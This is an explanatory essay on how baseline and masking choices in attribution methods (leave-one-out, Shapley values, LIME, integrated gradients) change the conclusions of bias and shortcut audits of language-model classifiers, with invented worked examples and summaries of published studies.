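# How baseline and masking choices change the conclusions of attribution-based model audits

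## What an attribution-based audit does

Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to a model's output. With language models, the parts are usually words. If a classifier marks an email as spam, the attribution for "prize" may be high and the attribution for "the" close to zero. Auditors treat these scores as evidence about the model. For instance, high scores on the names of religions suggest that a hate speech detector reacts to the group a comment mentions and not to what the commenter wrote about it. The audit verdict is the conclusion the auditor draws, which can be a yes or no or a grade.

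Most of these methods compare the model's output on the real text with its output on a text in which something is missing. Researchers call whatever stands in for the missing part the baseline. There is no obvious way to leave a word out of a text. An auditor can delete it or replace it with a special symbol or another word, and the model's output may differ each time.

### From text to probabilities

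Suppose a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative receives the two-word review "not bad". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. BERT, a Google language model on which many text classifiers are based, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). A tokenizer can split a longer word such as "spending" into "sp" and "ending", an example from *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on Meta's open-source attribution library Captum. An auditor who wants a score for the whole word then has to combine the scores of its pieces.

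For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. Its layers mix these lists, so the numbers for "bad" depend on the "not" beside it. The classifier then computes one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 0.85 for positive and 0 for negative become probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30.

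An attribution can explain either the logit or the probability, and the same word can look important on one scale and negligible on the other. With the negative logit at 0, raising the positive logit from 0 to 1 raises the positive-class probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising the logit from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 0.98 to 0.99.

BERT is an encoder model, which means that it processes a whole text at once and can use the words on both sides of each token to interpret it. To train it, its makers picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and had the model predict the originals. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a mask token replaces the last word of "this movie is great".

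Decoder models such as Llama work from left to right, using only earlier tokens to predict the next one. They are usually trained without a mask token. An auditor can classify a text with a decoder by asking it a question. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Qwen models a definition of hate speech and a comment, and asked whether the comment was hate speech. The output to explain is then the probability of the answer. If the answer has several tokens, Captum adds up the logarithms of their probabilities.

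Auditors often represent a missing word with one of three special tokens, all of which developers made for other purposes. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the documentation of a widely used model library, lists those purposes. The mask token is used in the gap-filling exercise just described. Padding tokens bring short texts up to the length of the longest text in a batch, and the model's attention mechanism ignores them. The unknown-word token stands for anything outside the vocabulary.

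The mask token comes closest to meaning "no word here", at least for a model that learned to fill gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes it, for one such model, as a learned representation of "no information at this position". BERT also learned to fill gaps, but Devlin and colleagues pointed out that it sees no mask tokens during fine-tuning, when developers train it further on labelled examples. A review classifier built from BERT therefore saw no masks while it learned to tell good reviews from bad.

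### Three ways to score a word

Suppose the classifier gives these outputs for "not bad" and for what remains after an auditor removes one or both words. The numbers are invented.

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.70 |
| not | 0.40 |
| bad | 0.10 |
| none | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out, the simplest method, scores a word as the output with the word minus the output without it. "Not" gets 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 and "bad" gets 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. These scores add up to 0.90, although the whole review changes the probability by only 0.20 from its value with no words. The two words work as a unit, so removing either one loses their combined effect, and leave-one-out counts that loss in both scores.

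In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) scored each word in a sentiment classifier's input by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word was erased. Some scores were negative, meaning the model did better without the word. One such word was "shame", in a review that praised a film for evoking it.

Shapley values deal with the double counting. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the output changes as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change. For a text with the set of words *N*, *n* of them in all, and a model output *f*, the value of word *i* is

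$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *S* runs over all selections of the other words, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before *i*.

Two words can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half. "Not" changes the output by 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 if it is added first and by 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 if it is added second, so its value is 0.25. "Bad" changes the output by −0.40 or by 0.30, which averages to −0.05. The values now add up to 0.20, as they should. "Bad" now counts slightly against the positive label, whereas under leave-one-out it counted in favour.

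Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular SHAP method on these values. They proved that no other scores of this additive kind have all three of these properties: the scores account for the whole output, a feature missing from the input gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. Computing the scores exactly means considering every subset of the words, and a text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so in practice the tools use a sample.

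LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates a complicated classifier with a simple model. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing and represents each copy as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each word present and a zero for each word absent. It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a linear model that predicts each result by adding a constant to the weights of the words present. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The fitted word weights are the attributions.

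"Not bad" has four possible copies. If all four count equally, the fit gives 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", the same as the Shapley values. As the empty copy counts for less, the weights move towards the leave-one-out scores of 0.60 and 0.30. On a text this short, the sign of the weight for "bad" therefore depends on a setting that few users look at. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular weighting makes LIME's fit reproduce Shapley values for texts of any length.

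Ribeiro and colleagues also ran what amounts to an early audit. Their classifier distinguished newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out texts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which belong to the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They concluded that nobody should trust the classifier, despite its accuracy.

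The text given to the classifier can be strange. ELI5, a library that works like LIME, generates 5,000 distorted copies by default, and its documentation, *black box text classifiers*, prints one that begins "As my kidney , isn' any can". A model's response to such out-of-distribution text, which is unlike anything in its training data, may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

There is also more than one way to produce the copies. The last row of the table stands for a review with no words, which could be an empty string or two mask tokens. If the empty string gives 0.50 and the two masks give 0.30, with the other rows unchanged, then using the masks instead of the empty string raises the Shapley value of "not" from 0.25 to 0.35 and that of "bad" from −0.05 to +0.05. An auditor who asked whether "bad" counts against a review would get opposite answers from the same model, text and formula.

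Gradient-based methods have the same problem. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up the model's sensitivity to its input along a path that starts from a baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, treats choosing that baseline as a key step.

### The five steps of an audit

An audit has to turn scores for single words into a judgement about a model. The work falls into five steps.

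1. Choose the features. These can be tokens, words, phrases or whole sentences. Wang and colleagues picked out words that mark race, gender or religion. Miglani and colleagues suggest grouping features that go together, such as a city and its state, and removing them as one.
2. Choose a removal method, the rule for making a feature absent.
3. Compute the scores, with leave-one-out, Shapley values, LIME or something else. Wang and colleagues ran 16 variants of the common methods side by side.
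4. Aggregate over examples. Li and colleagues averaged a word's scores over all the test sentences that contained it. Where a comment held several identity words, Wang and colleagues kept the score with the largest absolute value; taking the sum or the average gave them similar results.
5. Apply a threshold, above which a score counts as reliance. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a SHAP procedure that labels a word of a prompt "unsafe" if its score exceeds a cutoff, tuned beforehand on separate data.

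Removal is a separate step because it is independent of the scoring formula. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) described 26 existing methods by three choices: how the method removes features, what model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. They recombined these choices to build and compare more than 60 new methods. An auditor who reports only that they used "Shapley values" has therefore not specified the removal method.

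In practice, the removal method is usually the software's default. For example, the prompt safety paper describes how to add up the scores of word pieces and how to tune the cutoff, but on removal it mentions only that SHAP masks subsets of tokens. In the SHAP library, the masker is an optional argument. If the user names no replacement token, the text masker uses the tokenizer's own mask token, or three dots if the tokenizer has none. The same code will therefore run a BERT classifier on texts with mask tokens and a decoder without a mask token on texts with dots. An auditor who compares the two models this way has changed the removal method along with the model, perhaps without noticing.

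Other libraries use other defaults. LIME deletes every occurrence of the word. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* says the baseline "needs to be carefully chosen by the user", but the leave-one-out routine in Captum's *Feature Ablation* uses zero if the user doesn't choose one. When a user called JanAthmer asked how to set a different baseline in Inseq, a library for explaining generated text, a developer replied that Inseq used the unknown-word token and did not yet let users change it.

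Auditors use the resulting scores to reach three kinds of verdict. The first is that the model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for the answer, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup messages. The second is that the model shows demographic bias, meaning that words about characteristics such as gender, race or religion affect the output where they should not. For example, Miglani and colleagues found that "Dave" and "His" made a language model more likely to give a lawyer golf as a hobby and less likely to give cooking. The third concerns the quality of the attributions themselves. A common check, taught to interpretability students in Bau Lab's *Week 7*, is to remove the high-scoring words and see whether the output changes more than it does when low-scoring words are removed. The removal method can therefore affect this verdict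 twice, first in producing the scores and then in testing them.

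## Ways to make a word absent, and the question each one asks

Each way of leaving a word out of a text answers a different question about the model. There are six main removal methods.

### Six removal methods

Suppose a model rates job applications from 0 to 1, and an auditor wants to know how much the first word matters in "She led a sales team for six years."

With deletion, the auditor removes the word and every later word moves up one place. The output is the score for a shorter text that never contained the word. That text may be ungrammatical. Deleting "she" from "She led a sales team for six years" leaves a normal CV line, but deleting "led" leaves "She a sales team for six years".

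Replacing a word with a mask token keeps the other words in their positions. If the model was trained to fill in masked words, its output approximates a prediction made without information about which word was there. For other models, the mask is an unfamiliar token.

Replacing a word with the unknown-word token shows how the model responds to an unfamiliar word, such as a rare surname in a job application. Replacing it with a padding token shows how the model responds to filler, unless the software excludes that position from attention, as it does with ordinary padding.

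Papers do not always make clear which token they used. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied how small formatting changes in a prompt alter the way 50 open models combine its words. They write that they replaced words with a mask token, and that this removes a word's meaning without out-of-distribution artifacts, but these models are decoders, which usually have no mask token. According to an appendix, the "mask" was the unknown-word token for Mistral, a padding token for the first Olmo models, a token meant for padding visual input for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and the end-of-text token for Qwen2.5 and the other Qwen3 sizes. The paper also compares Qwen3 models by size, so the removal method changed along with the size. An end-of-text token normally marks the boundary between two documents,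 so in the middle of a sentence it may affect the output in ways that have little to do with the missing word.

An auditor with access to the model's internals can leave the text unchanged and block attention to the word. Attention lets each position in the text collect information from other positions, as a weighted average whose weights add up to one. The auditor sets the weight on "she" to zero and rescales the others. If a position had given 0.5 of its weight to "she", 0.3 to "led" and 0.2 to "team", then "led" now gets 0.6 and "team" 0.4. The auditor has to do this in every layer, because otherwise other positions can pick up the word's information in one layer and pass it on in the next. The output shows what the model would do if no other position could collect information from the word.

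The auditor can also replace "she" with a specific alternative, such as "he". The attribution then compares two words rather than removing one, and it holds only for that pair. Comparing "she" with "they" might give a different answer.

The last option is to average over many possible replacements. The auditor replaces the word repeatedly, runs the model on each version and takes the mean. This requires a decision about where the replacements come from. Let $x_S$ be the words the auditor keeps and $x'_{\bar S}$ the replacements for the others. With independent replacement, the auditor draws the replacements without regard to the words kept:

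$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

With conditional replacement, the auditor draws each replacement as often as it occurs alongside the words kept:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x' \mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the draws, and $v(S)$ replaces $f(S)$ in the Shapley formula. Independent replacement may turn "she" into "of" or "seven", while conditional replacement will mostly produce "he", "I", a name, or "she" again. Independent replacement is also called "marginal", "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional replacement is also called "observational" or "on-manifold".

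The conditional version is harder to compute because nobody knows the true probabilities. Estimating them by counting in a corpus works poorly for text because most long sentences occur only once. The original word may be the only recorded way to complete "… led a sales team for six years", which makes its attribution zero. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found conditional Shapley values "highly sensitive to data sparsity" for this kind of reason. Input Marginalization, a method made for text, uses a language model to generate the replacements instead.

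### A hiring score under five removal methods

Suppose the model gives the full sentence a score of 0.60. The auditor decided in advance to count an attribution of 0.05 or more, in either direction, as reliance on gender. As in leave-one-out, each attribution is 0.60 minus the score after removal. All the numbers are invented.

| Removal method | What the model processes | Score | Attribution of "she" | Verdict |
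|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Led a sales team for six years" | 0.62 | −0.02 | No reliance |
| Mask token | A mask token in place of "she" | 0.52 | +0.08 | Reliance, in favour of "she" |
| Blocked attention | The full sentence, with "she" unreadable | 0.57 | +0.03 | No reliance |
| Swap | "He led a sales team for six years" | 0.68 | −0.08 | Reliance, against "she" |
| Conditional average | "He", "she" or "I" in first place | 0.644 | −0.044 | No reliance |

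Three methods show no gender bias in the model, and two show bias but differ on which gender it favours. The mask result may have nothing to do with gender, since the model might give a lower score to any sentence with an unfamiliar symbol. The auditor could check this by masking a word that should not affect the score.

For the average, suppose the replacement is "he" 50% of the time, "she" 40% of the time and "I" 10% of the time, and that the sentence with "I" scores 0.64. The mean score is 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.644. The attribution is about half as large as under the swap, mainly because 40% of the draws put "she" back.

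This dilution gets worse when the other words make the gender easier to predict. In "She captained the women's football team", conditional replacement might restore "she" 95% of the time and choose "he" otherwise. If "he" still scores 0.08 more than "she", the attribution is 0.05 × −0.08 = −0.004. A model could therefore penalise "she" in every such sentence and still pass an audit based on leave-one-out scores.

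The swap is the most direct test of whether a man would get a higher score for the same sentence. In the football example, however, it produces "He captained the women's football team", which describes an unusual situation, and the score may change for that reason.

### Removing part of a fact

Removal can also leave text that is fluent but false. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) studies a language model that predicts, for example, whether someone earns more than $50,000 from a row of census data written as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". Tokenizers can split "age:50" into several tokens. An auditor who masks only the "5" may leave "age:0", so the model predicts the income of someone aged 0. The change in its output is then weak evidence of how much it relied on the age being 50.

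Chaudhary and colleagues address this by treating each field as one unit and removing its name and value together, without replacing them. The instructions around the data stay the same. They then removed fields in order of their attributions and found that the model's confidence fell faster than when they removed fields at random. This supports the scores overall, but it does not isolate the effect of removing whole fields, because they compared their ranking with random order and a ranking from a different kind of model, not with token-by-token masking. A row without an age may also be unlike the model's training data if every row there had one.

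The same thing can happen in ordinary prose. If a tokenizer splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending", deleting "sp" leaves a different English word. Deleting a whole word can also change the meaning, as when removing "no" from "no history of asthma" leaves "history of asthma". An auditor who wants to know what the model does without information on asthma has to remove the whole phrase.

### Integrated gradients and its baseline

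Integrated gradients works on the numbers in the embeddings instead of the words themselves. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. Using the gradient at the real input alone would be misleading, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains for image classifiers. Once a model is confident, small changes to a feature barely affect the output, even if the model depends heavily on that feature.

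This is why the method adds up gradients all the way from the baseline to the real input. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution of the $i$-th number is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The path is a straight line, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ every number is halfway between its baseline value and its real value. A point halfway between two word embeddings usually matches no real word. To score a word, the auditor adds up the attributions of the numbers in its embedding.

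The attributions add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property, called completeness, holds for any baseline if the model is sufficiently smooth. It is also one assumption of an impossibility theorem about what attributions can reveal.

Completeness does not determine which baseline an auditor should choose. For example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ has the value 1 at the input (1, 1), and its gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$.

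- From the baseline (0, 0), both numbers rise together, so both gradients equal $\alpha$. The integral of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is one half, and each feature gets ½.
- From (1, 0), $x_1$ never changes. The factor $x_1 - x'_1$ is zero, so $x_1$ gets 0. The gradient for $x_2$ is 1 all the way, so $x_2$ gets 1.
- From (0, 1), the roles are reversed, and $x_1$ gets 1.

In all three cases the attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires. The function needs both features, and the baseline determines how the attribution is divided between them. Starting from (1, 0) measures what $x_2$ adds when $x_1$ is already present.

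A feature that equals its baseline always gets zero attribution, however the model uses it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is also 0, integrated gradients assigns blood sugar no importance, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

One response is to average the attributions over many baselines. For $f = x_1 x_2$, an equal mix of (1, 0) and (0, 1) again gives each feature one half. A mix with 90% of the weight on (1, 0) gives 0.9 to $x_2$. The auditor now has to choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single baseline.

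For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends an all-zero embedding as the baseline. It argues that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents the extreme of unimportance, but it concedes that the all-zero input is not a valid text. It also advises developers to check that the model's score at the baseline is near zero. If the score is a probability, a two-class classifier cannot meet this condition for both classes, because the two probabilities add up to one.

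Later papers have not settled on a default:

- Zero: Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used zero embeddings and 50 steps along the path to find which words lead a model to classify a prompt as a test.
- Padding: *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes the padding embedding as the usual choice. So do Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, who used integrated gradients to find the useful parts of a model's written reasoning.
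- Several side by side: *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists zero, mask, padding and the mean of all the embeddings as options for RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT.
- End of sequence: Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, replaced words with the end-of-sequence token. Their method compares two complete runs of the model instead of following a path between them, but it needs a reference input all the same.

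The software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a limited number of points, or steps, along the path. If the attributions do not add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, the approximation is poor. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran this check on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The median gap was 56% of the change in output with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. The model switches subnetworks abruptly along the path, and gradients do not capture these jumps. When Nguyen held the choice of subnetworks fixed, the gap fell steadily as steps were added, to 17% with 200.

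### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 over whether replacements should be independent or conditional. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a choice between explaining what a particular model does with its inputs and explaining the patterns in the data. Both kinds of replacement give the same attributions if the features are independent, but words in a sentence are strongly dependent, so the choice matters for text.

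Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued for independent replacement. Their case has four premises:

1. The thing to explain is a program that turns inputs into an output. How the features influence each other in the outside world is beside the point.
2. Inside this system, the inputs cause the output. To find out what an input does, one should set it by hand and watch the output.
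3. Setting some inputs by hand leaves the rest as they were, with their usual joint distribution. The average output is then the one that independent replacement gives.
4. An input that the program never uses should get a score of zero.

Conditional replacement violates the fourth premise. In their example, the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. In the data, both features are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability. Suppose both are 1. The average output is ½ when neither feature is known. Knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so conditional replacement raises the output to 1 and credits $x_2$ with the increase of ½. If $x_1$ is already known, $x_2$ adds 0. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is the average of these two contributions, ¼. Under independent replacement, it is 0. A similar error in text would be an explanation that gives half of the credit to the applicant's first name when the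 model uses only the pronoun.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement but approximated it with independent replacement because that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues thought the definition was wrong and should have used independent replacement. They warned against "improving" SHAP by approximating conditional replacement more closely.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, took the other side. Their argument runs as follows:

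1. Developers train and test a model on realistic inputs. On other inputs its outputs are uncontrolled and may be wildly wrong.
2. Independent replacement splices together pieces of different examples, and most of the results are unrealistic.
3. Two models that give the same outputs on all realistic inputs have the same biases, so they should get the same explanation.
4. Independent replacement can give them different explanations, because it depends on their outputs for unrealistic inputs.

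To test this, they trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two versions made identical predictions for 98.5% of the data. With independent replacement, the attribution of sex in the second version was zero. With conditional replacement, both versions got similar attributions. An auditor who relied on independent replacement would therefore have cleared a model that treated men and women much as before.

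A second experiment concerned the first two premises. Frye and colleagues generated data with 20 features and included some outliers whose first five features broke the usual pattern. A correct explanation of why a point was an outlier should give those five the highest scores. Independent replacement failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement failed far less often, but the researchers had created the data and could draw from the exact conditional distribution. With text, an auditor has to estimate that distribution, and errors in the estimate affect the attributions.

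The two sides disagree most directly about what it means to depend on a feature. The penalised census model may have stopped using the "sex" field and inferred sex from other fields instead. In that case, Janzing and colleagues would say that the model does not use sex, since changing the field does nothing, while Frye and colleagues would say that it still depends on sex, since it uses the information. Both descriptions are accurate. An auditor who wants to know whether deleting the field would change any decisions needs independent replacement. Conditional replacement comes closer to showing whether the decisions track people's sex, but a high score would not show that the model infers sex, because sex would also get credit if the model used only working hours and men and women in the data worked different hours.

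Chen and colleagues showed this with health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. Independent replacement gave the index zero importance, while conditional replacement gave it some importance because it correlates with features the model used, such as waist circumference. They pointed out that conditional replacement could help detect a model that depends on a sensitive feature its developers had excluded.

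Chen and colleagues concluded that the right choice depends on the application, and gave two examples. In the first, a model predicts whether loan applicants will default, and rejected applicants want to know what to change. They ranked each applicant's features by their attributions and set up to ten of them to the average value, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement. This result was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model, independent replacement ranks features by how much the output changes when they are set to the average, which is what the test measures. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without affecting the others.

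In the second case, biologists want to know which genes determine the response to a cancer drug, and do not care about any particular model. Chen and colleagues used real gene data from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional replacement recovered more of the 40, because the model had picked single genes out of correlated groups, and conditional replacement spread the credit across each group. Independent replacement did about as well on a different model that already spread its weight across correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

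The loan case is the closer analogy for audits, since an auditor usually wants to know about a particular model. Chen and colleagues thought that being true to the model was best for most uses of explainable AI. The main reason for caution is Frye and colleagues' experience with the census model, which shows that a developer can train a model to pass an audit.

Other researchers have looked for a compromise between independent and conditional replacement. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) weights the model's output by how common the input is in the data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps independent replacement but restricts it to realistic inputs. Its experiments included a classifier of criminal defendants that used only race on realistic inputs and behaved differently on unrealistic ones. The restricted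 method ranked race first for most defendants, while unrestricted independent replacement and conditional replacement both ranked an unrelated column first more often than race. The restricted method relies on a second classifier to identify realistic inputs correctly.

*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) argues that no distribution is correct in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation. There is still no consensus. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice "a source of controversy", while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that the conditional version "has become standard" and does not consider the other. The experiments described here all used tabular data. They show why the choice matters, but they don't measure how large the difference is for a typical sentence.

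### The Attribution Contract

If several questions are legitimate, authors should at least state which one they are answering. Nguyen proposes that every attribution for a generative language model come with a "contract" that specifies five things, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- the score to explain, such as the logit or the probability of a token
- the conditioning, meaning what stays fixed while the method varies the rest
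- the output to explain, which can be one token or a whole answer
- the process that generates the text, such as writing from left to right or gradually filling in a masked text
- the eligible features, meaning the parts of the input that can receive a score.

Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When the model produces "noir", its input contains the English sentence and the three French words it has already written. If all of these words are eligible for credit, "Le chien est" gets much of it, because it helps predict an adjective like "noir". If only the prompt is eligible, the credit goes mainly to "black". Someone who sees high scores on the French words might wrongly conclude that the prompt hardly mattered, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

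To measure the effect, Nguyen had OLMoE answer 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each and applied integrated gradients. When everything was eligible, the model's earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Most of the remainder went to tokens that mark the structure of the chat. Nguyen then held the model's words fixed and made only the prompt eligible. This also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63, where 1 would mean no change, and nearly half of the top five tokens were different.

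The choice of score mattered even more. Explaining a token's probability and explaining its log probability gave rankings with a correlation of only 0.47, even though log probability always increases with probability. These figures come from one model and short answers, so they may not apply to long texts.

The five items do not include the baseline, so a reader could know all five and still not know whether the eligible words were compared with zeros, padding or a mask token. As the example of $x_1 x_2$ shows, that choice can move all of the credit from one feature to another. Nguyen used zero embeddings for the eligible words throughout. In practice the baseline is closely tied to the conditioning, because Nguyen held the model's own words fixed along the path by setting the baseline at their positions to their real embeddings.

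An auditor who adopts the contract should therefore add the removal method as a sixth item. Liang and colleagues come close to this. They state that they replace the selected prompt words with the end-of-sequence token, keep the model's answer fixed, and explain the resulting change in the answer's log-probability. This makes clear what the scores compare, although an end-of-sequence token may not be a good stand-in for a missing word.

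## How altered inputs leave the training distribution

A replacement for a removed word is neutral only if the model learned to treat it as neutral. All the common removal methods can produce out-of-distribution inputs, though for different reasons.

### How each method makes the input strange

Deleting words can break the grammar. It also moves later words to earlier positions, which can affect the output because a language model processes each token together with its position. Deleting one word may do little harm, since the training data includes text where people left words out by mistake. But LIME and Shapley values also need outputs for texts that have lost half their words or more. *ICE* (2026), a paper on testing explanations, suggests that deleting most of a long film review leaves the model with badly degraded input. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points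 out that because of such problems, many implementations substitute a fixed token to keep the length stable.

If the fixed token is padding, its embedding is often untrained, because attention normally ignores padding and so training doesn't adjust it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a search for under-trained tokens in language models, notes that many models have untrained padding and unknown-word tokens. If an auditor puts an untrained padding token in the middle of a sentence and lets the model attend to it, the model receives an embedding it never learned to use.

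*To See the Unseen* (2026) examines untrained embeddings in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google whose vocabulary of 262,144 tokens includes 99 that are deliberately unused. In all four model sizes, the embeddings of these unused tokens were more similar to one another than those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens, so they are not scattered at random among the ordinary ones. A padding token that training never adjusts could end up in a similar state. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains the reasoning of models that process images and text, still tests its attributions by replacing words of the question with padding tokens. One of its tests starts with every word replaced by padding, then restores the real words in groups.

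*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that decoders trained to predict the next token have no learned state for "absent", so neither zeros nor padding can represent it. A mask token is usually no better, because next-token training gives it no special role. *Fishing for Magikarp* found that mask tokens expected to be untrained had often appeared in training, probably because code and guides about language models contain them. A model that saw the token in such text may have learned what usually follows it there, but not that it marks a missing word.

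Blocking attention adds no unfamiliar token, but it creates a gap in the middle of the text, whereas ordinary padding sits at one end. Integrated gradients departs furthest from real text because most points on its path are blends of embeddings that match no word.

### Two effects in one number

When the output changes after a removal, the model has lost information and has also received a strange input. In the hiring example, masking "she" lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.52. Suppose that a version of the model that had learned to handle missing words would have given 0.58. Then only 0.02 of the attribution comes from losing the pronoun, and the other 0.06 comes from the mask. In symbols, with $x$ for the full text, $\tilde{x}$ for the altered text, $x_S$ for the words kept and $f^*$ for the imagined version of the model,

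$$f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) = \underbrace{f(x) - f^*(x_S)}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{f^*(x_S) - f(\tilde{x})}_{\text{strange input}}$$

The auditor only observes the total.

Adding strange tokens without removing anything is one way to isolate the second effect. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) did this to study a common software error, in which a program fails to exclude padding from attention. They put between 1 and 128 padding tokens in front of prompts for ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. When asked "Are you a human?", the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave sensible answers with up to four padding tokens, an empty answer with eight and gibberish with sixteen. Padding affected the newer Llama models less, and the quality of the Gemma models' answers held steady throughout.

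The padding also changed measurements of social bias, even though all the words of the questions were still present. On a standard set of questions about stereotypes, Llama 3.1 showed less age bias as padding increased. Its bias about physical appearance on ambiguous questions rose until the padding reached 16 tokens, then fell. One question asked whether a grandfather or a grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, but the text did not give enough information to tell. Without padding, the model chose the grandfather. With one or two padding tokens it said that it could not tell, and with 16 it chose the grandson. An auditor who replaces words with padding puts it in the middle of the text and usually uses less of it, so the effect may differ.

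### The argument of Hase, Xie and Bansal

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) pointed out a weakness in the idea of separating the two effects. They argued that when a single trained model's output changes, the cause is unambiguously the replacement of a word. A model that had learned to handle the altered text would have been trained on different data and would be a different model. The $f^*$ in the equation therefore does not describe the model under audit.

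They thought that the case against strange inputs needed a better argument, and based theirs on what readers take an attribution to mean:

1. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data about a word as evidence for or against a decision.
2. The altered inputs are out of distribution. They do not come from the data used to train the model, or to fine-tune it if it was fine-tuned.
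3. The model had no data from which to learn its outputs on such inputs. Those outputs therefore depend heavily on its priors, which are tendencies built in by its design and settings, and on its random initialisation, the random numbers from which training starts.
4. Attributions computed from these outputs partly reflect the priors and the random numbers, so they do not mean what readers take them to mean.

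Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they took from Jacovi and Goldberg.

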